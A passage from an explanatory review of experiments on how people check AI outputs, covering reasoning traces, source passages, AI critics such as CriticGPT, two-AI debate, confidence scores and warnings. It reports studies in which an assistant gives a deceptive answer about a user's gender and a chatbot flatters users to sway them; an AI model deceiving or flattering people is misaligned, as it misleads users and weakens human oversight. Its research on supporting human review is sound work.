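| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people shown a reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as people shown arguments on both sides. Compared with people who saw only the answer, they accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only about two points more of the wrong ones. Another table in the paper shows no increase in wrong answers accepted, with 54.0 percent for the trace and 54.2 percent for the answer alone. The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right from wrong, but its figures don't support the conclusion about traces.

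The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was highest for people who saw only the answer, at 47.3 percent, compared with 41.9 percent with the reasoning trace and 40.9 percent with two-sided arguments. The researchers attribute the high answer-only figure to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups knew no more.

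The paper's case is stronger for the one-sided argument, because people accepted wrong answers most often when they saw one. They accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided arguments, but they also rejected more right answers than they did with the full reasoning trace. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, they would approve about eight fewer wrong outputs with two-sided arguments than with the trace, and reject 75 more right ones. That trade-off might be worthwhile for outputs about cancer treatment, but probably not for outputs about spoiled food.

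All of these differences are uncertain. Each group gave about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven points, even if we treat every verdict as independent. The 6.4-point advantage of two-sided arguments over the answer alone could easily be chance. Reviewers who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers, and that increase is more than twice its standard error, so it is less likely to be chance.

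Participants' sense of understanding was unreliable. In 83 percent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the reasoning trace. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments from only the question and the answer, with no information about how R1 had reached it. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent and 67 percent when they found it unhelpful.

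Written reasons helped less in a task people could do themselves. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, had 95 people judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80 percent of the time. Adding written reasons increased overreliance. When the advice was wrong, trained tutors made errors on 75 percent of items, up from 66 percent with the advice alone, and other participants on 80 percent, up from 75.5. The reasons also made people less likely to reject good advice, and the net effect on accuracy was not significant. Average time per item rose from about 6 seconds to 10 for the tutors and from about 7 to 12 for the others. GPT-4 is now an old model, and people who decide in ten seconds aren't studying the reasons closely.

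### Errors planted in the reasoning

Researchers can easily count a reader's acceptance of a right answer as success even if the reader never noticed a flaw in the reasoning behind it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people about the reasoning directly. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied whether the verdict matched the label in the dataset the situations came from.

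| Reasoning | Flagged as wrong, all verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |

Judging by the false alarm rate in the first row, people could tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, but they missed about 60 percent of the omissions. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Even so, this is worrying, because omissions were the most common error Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six real models.

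People flagged more errors when the verdict did not match the label. At first sight this suggests that a suspicious conclusion makes readers look harder at the reasoning. But false alarms rose as well, from 4 to 27 percent. The gap between contradictory and sound reasoning was 51 points for matching verdicts and 55 points for the others, and for missing steps it shrank from 27 points to 21. So readers seem to have become more willing to object without getting much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. (Some of those false alarms may have been reasonable, since a reader who rejects a conclusion has grounds to suspect the argument for it.)

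The relevant figures for the claims officer are those for matching verdicts, because the wrong payment looks about right and so would not prompt her to question the reasoning.

Wording had a smaller effect. People flagged 40.5 percent of reasoning that used confident words such as "definitely" and 50.4 percent of reasoning that used tentative words such as "possibly". The trust they reported barely differed between the two. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that confident language makes people less likely to detect errors. But these percentages appear to include flags on sound reasoning, because they average 46 percent, while the three flawed types alone average 58 percent. Some of the drop with confident wording may therefore be a drop in false alarms.

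Moral judgements are also an unusual test because readers can disagree about the verdict for their own reasons, whereas an insurance claim has a correct answer.

### The layout of the reasoning

The way reasoning is set out can affect how easy it is to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, and the researchers kept only the problems it answered correctly in every format. They then put a wrong calculation or a false premise into some of the solutions.

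| Format | False alarm rate | Errors located | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Step-by-step reasoning chosen by vote from several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan followed by solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

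Plain steps did best on both measures. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst. People may like a plan because it makes the reasoning look organised, but it also gives them more text to check, and the calculation below a sound plan can still be wrong.

The difference in errors located is large enough to take seriously. The false alarm rates are much less certain because each format received at most 50 verdicts, divided between sound and faulty solutions, so the gap between 7.7 and 20.8 percent amounts to about three people. The comparison is also not perfectly even, since only two of the formats had errors in the factual research problems.

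These solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so a reader could go through every one. Coding agents often take dozens of actions in a session, and plain steps might lose their advantage when there are that many. An insurer choosing a display for its officers would do better to plant errors in some old claims and count how many the officers find with each display than to ask which one they like.

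## Do source passages or a second AI's check help reviewers verify an answer?

Source passages help reviewers catch wrong answers if reviewers read them and the passages cover the whole answer. A second AI's check can help too, mostly when it points to something the reviewer can look up. When the second AI just argues that the answer is right, reviewers accept more right answers but also many more wrong ones.

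With each recommendation, the insurer could include the policy paragraph that states the excess, or have another AI model read the recommendation and add the line "the excess matches the policy". The claims officer can read either in seconds, unlike a log. But the paragraph is evidence from which she has to draw her own conclusion, whereas the added line gives her the second model's conclusion.

### Full article, three paragraphs or an AI explanation

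In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-written answers about three articles on threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering details such as where the study took place and what it found. On average, 70 percent of the answers were correct. The researchers had a model write plausible wrong answers, such as giving Alberta as the location of a study done in Scotland.

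A third of the participants got the full article, another third got the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest got an AI-written explanation and could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
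| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. With *R* and *W* again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted, and 70 percent of answers right:

Acceptance = 0.7*R* + 0.3*W*

Accuracy = 0.7*R* + 0.3(1 − *W*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *W* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the AI explanation, *W* is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.60, so people caught only about 40 percent of the wrong answers.

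The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. Out of 100 answers, people with the explanation would misjudge about 19, accepting 18 wrong answers and rejecting one right one. People with the paragraphs would misjudge about 17, accepting six wrong answers and rejecting 11 right ones.

If only 10 percent of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would be the most accurate, at 92 percent, compared with 89 percent for the full-article group and 84 percent for the paragraph group.

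People in the explanation group also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group given the article and 4.3 in the group given the paragraphs. They did not trust the explanation itself more than the other groups trusted their aids. All three groups were about equally confident in their own judgements.

The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they used the same model that had written the answers, GPT-OSS-20B, and instructed it to justify them. It sometimes argued against the wrong answers anyway. The 40 percent figure therefore applies to explanations from an AI told to defend the answer, and a model told to look for faults might do better.

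### Answers that draw on a whole document

Irons and colleagues also split the answers by type, in an analysis they call exploratory. For short facts, such as the location, accuracy did not differ measurably between aids. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

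One sentence can be enough to verify where a study took place, but a list of three threats to a bird is harder to verify. The evidence may be scattered over several paragraphs, and three paragraphs can't show that the article mentions no fourth threat. The search also matched paragraphs to the words of the answer, so it tended to find text about what the answer included and could easily miss what the answer left out. Similarly, a search for "excess £350" would favour last year's policy over the renewal.

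When the evidence was insufficient, people with the paragraphs seem to have tended to reject the answer, while people with the explanation tended to accept it. For lists and summaries, the paragraph group accepted fewer answers than the full-article group, and the explanation group accepted more. Rejecting is safer when reviewing a payment, but someone then has to deal with the 16 percent of right answers that are rejected.

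The participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers, so specialists might have done better with any of the aids. The researchers also excluded responses from people who had barely opened their aid, so the results apply only to reviewers who look at the aid they are given.

### The same evidence with and without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated evidence from verdict more finely in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web for each claim in a sentence, picked out quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. Nine groups of people then checked sentences with different parts of this material, and a tenth group worked without it. Everyone could do their own online research.

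The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the AI was least sure of its verdict. The AI judged 60.5 percent of them correctly, and people without help averaged 69.3 percent. Search results with quotations raised people's accuracy to 73.3 percent, and no other form of help improved it significantly.

When the AI's verdict, which people did not see, was right, those given the quotations were correct 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, those given the quotations were correct 64.0 percent of the time and unaided people 61.5 percent, so the quotations did no measurable harm. Quotations can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The two unaided figures average about 67 percent, below the 69.3 percent reported overall, so at least one of them is probably slightly off.

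Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, much as they did in the CSIRO experiment.

The benefit of the quotations faded with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were more accurate without help, scoring 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1 percent. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now made people less accurate overall. So an employer that tests an aid on new staff may need to test it again a few months later.

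### Help that spreads the model's mistakes

A person is most useful as a check when the model is wrong, and some forms of help make people worse at checking in those cases. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged, for example, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

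They tested two forms of help:

- **Ranked candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its three most likely answers, each with a short reason. The person saw them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence, and chose a final answer.
- **Divided subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The person could edit those and had to answer the rest.

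| | Ranked candidates (Sonnet) | Divided subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong: unaided accuracy | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Model wrong: accuracy with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Model right: gain from help | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| All items: unaided accuracy | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items: accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help were right far less often on the items Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent of items, and unaided people were right on another 12.7 percent, so someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the people would reach 78.0 percent. With the ranked candidates, people were right on only 20.6 percent of Sonnet's errors, or about 7 percent of all items, which lowers that maximum to about 72 percent.

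No real method of choosing between the two came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, model, form of help and confidence measure. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below always using whichever of the two was more accurate. The room for improvement also depends on the tasks. In the earlier *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items.

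Sonnet's ranked candidate answers often included the right one. But on the deception questions, when its top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so the written reasons probably influenced them. In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked unaided called this deceptive, matching the answer key, but two of the three who saw candidates did not.

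When the work was split into subtasks, people often had little left to do. On cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the subtasks. In another case, every subtask Gemini filled in favoured the same wrong option, and all three people chose that option. Reviewing several small answers can feel careful even when the model wrote all of them.

These figures don't reliably measure the effect of the help. The comparison was observational, because Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The unaided people also never saw an AI answer, so the drop from 36.7 to 20.6 percent compares people answering questions alone with people answering them with suggestions. Nobody in the study started with a finished recommendation, as the claims officer does. Without further help, she might do no better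 than the people who had suggestions.

Results also varied a lot by task. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but ranked candidates lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. Neither assistant could search the web, which may have worsened its suggestions on the factual questions. Some of the model's supposed errors are also debatable. For example, one dataset asked people to guess which of two replies a user had preferred without showing them the earlier conversation.

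I still think the general pattern is real, because Irons and colleagues randomly assigned people to aids and also found that an AI's argument for an answer made people miss more errors.

### Asking the second AI to find faults

An *AI critic* is a model that looks for problems in work and describes them to a person. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained one called CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, then trained the model to write critiques that contractors rated highly.

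CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported more trivial problems and more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT. Asking a critic for a longer list of problems produces more real ones but also more false ones.

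The team also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and found a serious fault 24 percent of the time. Without critiques, a second person found a serious fault in only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had picked out. But picking out the answers that most need another look is also useful.

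*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on people's actual decisions. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff have to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students to do this check and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. It marked each requirement as satisfied or not and linked its reasons to quotations in the case files.

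Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26 percent faster. The paper's figures for each requirement imply that they found 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for the other students, and had a false alarm rate of about 6 percent, compared with about 11 percent. The AI explanation in the CSIRO study also reduced false alarms, but it led reviewers to miss many errors.

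The legal assistant differed from that explanation in ways that probably matter. It checked specific requirements and could report that one was not met, software confirmed that each quotation appeared in the files, and the students could open the files themselves. But every student with the assistant saw both its verdicts and its quotations, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. These students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that unaided students got right. The assistant was checking creditors' paperwork, so it might do worse at catching another AI's errors.

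Someone also has to catch the critic's mistakes. In Dong and colleagues' teaching-video study, the AI judged the videos, and reviewers caught 44 percent of the errors planted in its ratings, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Those reviewers had already rated the videos themselves. The claims officer would have no earlier judgement of their own to fall back on if a second AI approved the wrong excess.

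AI reviewers do notice issues that people miss. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT repeated only 10 percent of the human reviewers' comments but raised many other issues. About 40 percent of these were meaningful, so someone would still have to separate them from the rest. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), software projects adopted 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5 percent of human reviewers' suggestions. The AI suggestions may have been worse, or developers may have ignored good ones because an AI made them.

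Giving the same critique to several reviewers may also make them less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper prove very little, but an employer who pays for a second opinion should probably keep the first reviewer's AI critique away from the second reviewer.

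Another approach is to have two AIs debate each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. People chose before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

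The rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the debate helped. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and accuracy before the debate was below chance. If everyone had simply guessed after the debate, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people took part in this comparison, and a group that size could score 57.6 percent by guessing. Jain and colleagues found that opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed their fact-checkers, and the benefit of Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations was uncertain. So far, the evidence for critics is strongest when they point to a particular line of code or page that the reviewer can inspect.

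### What a citation proves

Suppose the insurer's agent adds the citation "Home policy, page 4: excess £350" to its page. The officer can use it to answer only some of their questions, even though it looks like proof.

| What she needs to know | How she can check | The £350 excess |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up | Yes, the policy is in the database |
| Is it the right source? | Find out what other sources there are | No, it is last year's policy |
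| Does it support the claim? | Read the passage | Yes, page 4 gives £350 |
| Is anything important missing? | Read the rest and any related documents | Yes, the renewal raised the excess to £600 |

Software can check whether a source exists, which would catch the invented cases that some lawyers have cited in court filings. But such a check may not show whether the source supports the claim. *GhostCite* (2026), a large survey of invalid citations, matches only titles, so a real paper that contradicts the claim would pass.

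In older systems, the cited sources often didn't support the claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven language models in which 50 to 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. Current models may well do better. The paper also cites research on how one such system worked internally, which found that whether it attached a citation was separate from whether the statement had come from the cited passage. So a cited passage can fully support a claim without showing how the AI arrived at it.

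The legal assistant reduced this problem by working in the opposite order. It first picked out quotations, then software located them in the files and discarded any it couldn't find. The model wrote its recommendation last. This makes invented quotations unlikely, but the evidence can still be incomplete. For each legal point, the assistant retrieved four or ten pages from files that averaged about 55 pages, so a genuine quotation might conflict with a page it didn't retrieve.

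A citation can also fail on relevance when everything else about it is right. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) argues that most research on citations examines whether the source supports the answer and overlooks whether the source suits the question. The expired policy is an example, and following the link would only make the officer more confident in the wrong payment.

Many readers don't open the sources an AI cites. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people used references most in ChatGPT, but even there the rates were only about 22 percent for hovering over a reference and 12 percent for clicking one. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. *Verified Misguidance* cites research in which more citations made an answer seem more credible, whether or not they supported it. *When Should I Trust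 This?* (2026) cites a study in which sources made people more confident in the AI's answers. Citations can therefore do harm when readers don't open them, because they raise trust without adding any checking.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a genuine source can still be hard to identify or inspect, as when an answer mentions an official report without linking to it. A reader who asks the chatbot to confirm the claim is still relying on the system that made it. Showing the passage beside the claim would remove the need to click, and the CSIRO results suggest that people who read such passages catch most obvious errors.

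Claims that something is absent from a source are the hardest to check, because there may be no passage to show the reviewer. If an AI says that an insurance policy has no exclusion for slow leaks, for example, the reviewer has to read the whole list of exclusions in the policy that is in force.

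## What do confidence figures and records of past errors add?

The claims officer could catch the wrong excess by opening the policy in force, but she does not have time to do that for every claim. A confidence figure or a record of past errors could help her choose which claims to check, provided it differs between right and wrong outputs. In experiments so far, such information has more reliably changed how much people trust AI than how many errors they catch.

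### Five signals and what they miss

The simplest signal is one confidence figure for the whole output. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 percent, or can use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. For other questions, the developer can ask the model whether its answer is true or false and use the probability of "true". Models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and a single number can't show which part of a page is doubtful.

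A hedge expresses doubt in words, as in "I am not sure that the excess is £350". Readers understand it easily, but if a model hedges every answer, they can't tell which ones are doubtful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

Highlighting marks individual words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of a word's tokens and calculated:

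Uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

A word made of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets an uncertainty score of 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.4. But these probabilities describe the model's choice of words, which is only loosely related to whether a statement is true. A model may split the probability between "pipe" and "pipework" when either would do, then assign a probability near 1 to £350, copied from last year's policy. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may also assume someone has checked the text without highlights.

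Developers can also run the same task several times and check whether the answers agree. If the insurer's agent opens last year's policy in some runs and the renewal in others, the disagreement would expose the problem. But if the search always lists last year's policy first, every run may give £350. According to *SpanUQ*, this method shows the least uncertainty when a model confidently repeats the same mistake.

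A missing-data notice states what the system lacked, for example "one photograph did not open". Ordinary software can produce a notice like this when it fails to read a file, without relying on the model's judgement, but it can't report a missing document that nobody looked for. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that telling people no source data exist has changed their behaviour in research, but they think an organisation's chatbot is unlikely to say so unprompted.

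### Right on average, useless for choosing

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. Suppose the insurer's agent is right 90 percent of the time and prints "90% confident" on every page. It is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help the officer decide which pages to check. To be useful for that, the figures also need *discrimination*, which means that wrong outputs tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

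The usual measure of discrimination is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 1 when confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 when it is no help in telling them apart, as when every output is given 90 percent.

Improving calibration does not necessarily improve discrimination, which is how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones. If a developer finds the agent overconfident and lowers every 95 percent to 80 and every 90 percent to 70, the figures may become more accurate, but the AUC stays the same because their order has not changed. Shi and colleagues, who used confidence to choose between human and AI answers, found that better-calibrated figures did not necessarily discriminate better. The models'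 stated confidence had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.68.

Yona and colleagues put the typical AUC at 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that has an AUC of 0.71 and answers 25 percent of questions wrong. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. The typical range is for models that answer from memory and may differ for agents that look things up.

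### Two hundred checks for a thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they will check about 20 of the wrong outputs. If they choose the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, and those include half of the wrong outputs, they will check 50.

We can work out roughly what AUC this takes. The most doubtful 200 outputs contain 50 of the 100 wrong ones and 150 of the 900 right ones, or 16.7 percent. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow normal curves of equal width, those shares put the centres of the curves 0.97 standard deviations apart. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, the AUC is Φ(0.97/√2), or about 0.75. The same method gives the other rows:

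| AUC | Wrong outputs among the 200 checked |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (random choice, or the same score for every output) | 20 |
| 0.60 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 50 |
| 0.85 | 66 |

So even a mediocre score can more than double the number of errors that reviewers reach, though they may not catch them all. If they recognise 39 percent, as in the coding experiment, they will catch about 20 errors with the score and eight without it.

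The 800 unchecked outputs still contain 50 errors, including many where the model was confidently wrong. The insurer could spend 150 checks on the most doubtful outputs and 50 on a random sample of the rest. That would reach about 45 errors instead of 50, but would give the insurer a rough idea of how many errors the score misses.

### What people do with confidence displays

People who judge AI answers by their text do much worse than they could with the model's own confidence figures. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models are now old.

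The models' internal confidence had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of people who read the ordinary explanations. In the example above, that is the difference between reaching about 50 errors and reaching 30. The researchers chose questions spread across the models' confidence levels, which may have inflated the models' AUCs.

Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). People were less confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more doubt. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

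Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This is encouraging, but the result was simulated from existing responses. No participant used a system that matched its hedges to its confidence, so we don't know how people would respond to one over time.

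People can learn to correct for badly calibrated confidence scores if they find out the right answers. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could use only the AI's confidence to judge. With an overconfident AI, they were right 55 percent of the time in the first ten trials and 87 percent in the last ten. They accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first and 19 percent by the end.

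A quarter of the participants saw a reversed score, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose only from 42 to 69 percent, and 44 percent of them never learned to use the score well. These scores were far more informative than real confidence scores, since someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97 percent of the time. Every participant also learned the correct answer immediately, which a claims officer rarely does. With feedback, people can learn that a score of 95 percent really means 70 percent, but practice won't help if right and wrong outputs both get 95 percent.

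Villavicencio and colleagues tested the kinds of uncertainty signal that current models produce. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it as a single figure, a diagram with a figure for each reasoning step, or highlighted words. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

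| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Single figure | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Figure for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI significantly more often overall. They accepted about six points more of the right answers and about six points more of the wrong ones, so they became more trusting without getting better at telling the two apart. The smaller gap for the single figure could be chance, and no display significantly changed accuracy. (Another table in the paper puts acceptance of wrong answers without a display at 47.2 percent, which would make all three displays look worse.)

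The figures for each step made people less confident in their own answers, yet people also checked less, following links on 32 percent of questions compared with 56 percent in the group without a display. They aimed their checks better, searching the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, but this did not lead to more correct answers. The questions may have been too hard, since one participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

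Telling people what to check seems to work better. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to review long AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate, and allowed them only five checks per text. On one text, each person saw every sentence labelled as having low, medium or high support. On another, they used *U-Lens*, a tool that listed doubtful points in ranked order, with reasons for doubt and suggestions for checking.

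The ranked list clearly helped people choose what to check. With the labels, they used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on points that contained no error. With the list, they used 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements of the points they checked were right 72.5 percent of the time with the list and 62.5 percent with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance. Six participants worried that the list broke up their reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Someone reading that way could easily miss an omission like the unopened renewal.

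Other studies find that confidence figures affect people's feelings more than their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent.

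### Accuracy figures and general warnings

An overall accuracy figure can help the insurer decide how many claims to check, but like "90%" printed on every page, it can't help the officer choose between two claims. The figure can also be out of date or wrong, as when doctors in the heart-sound study heard that an AI was 96 percent accurate just before it failed.

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" contains even less information, and most people already know it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred guidance to check results. About three-quarters of those asked said they checked AI output at least some of the time, though these reports may be inaccurate.

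Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies relevant to AI advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which researchers often treat as one. A warning can increase doubt without affecting the other two. In one study they cite, the standard ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by specific false claims. Few of the studies involved a real organisation's adviser. Most measured only whether people acted on the answer, so they can't show at which stage a warning fails.

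Even strong warnings may affect opinions more than behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Labels that explained the flattery made people rate the chatbot as less objective, but had limited effect on its influence. A label that only identified it as AI did not significantly change people's opinions. Personal dilemmas have no correct answer to check, so this is only indirect evidence about errors.

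A specific warning should help more than a general one, since it can point to the doubtful claim. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) reports a small pilot in which 18 people answered history questions with AI help. When the AI's answer contained a subtle error, people were right 64 percent of the time without a warning, 81 percent with a general warning and 89 percent with a warning about that error. For more obvious errors, the figures were 56, 69 and 81 percent.

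The pilot had about six people in each group, so it can't overturn the weaker results for general warnings from larger studies. The researchers had also planted the errors, so they knew what to warn about. A real system would have to detect the error first, and one participant asked why a system that could do that didn't just give the right answer.

### Describing where a system tends to fail

A failure description names a type of case that an AI often gets wrong. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested such descriptions in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a description whenever an item belonged to a type the AI handled badly. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary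 items but on only three of the ten from the two types it handled badly.

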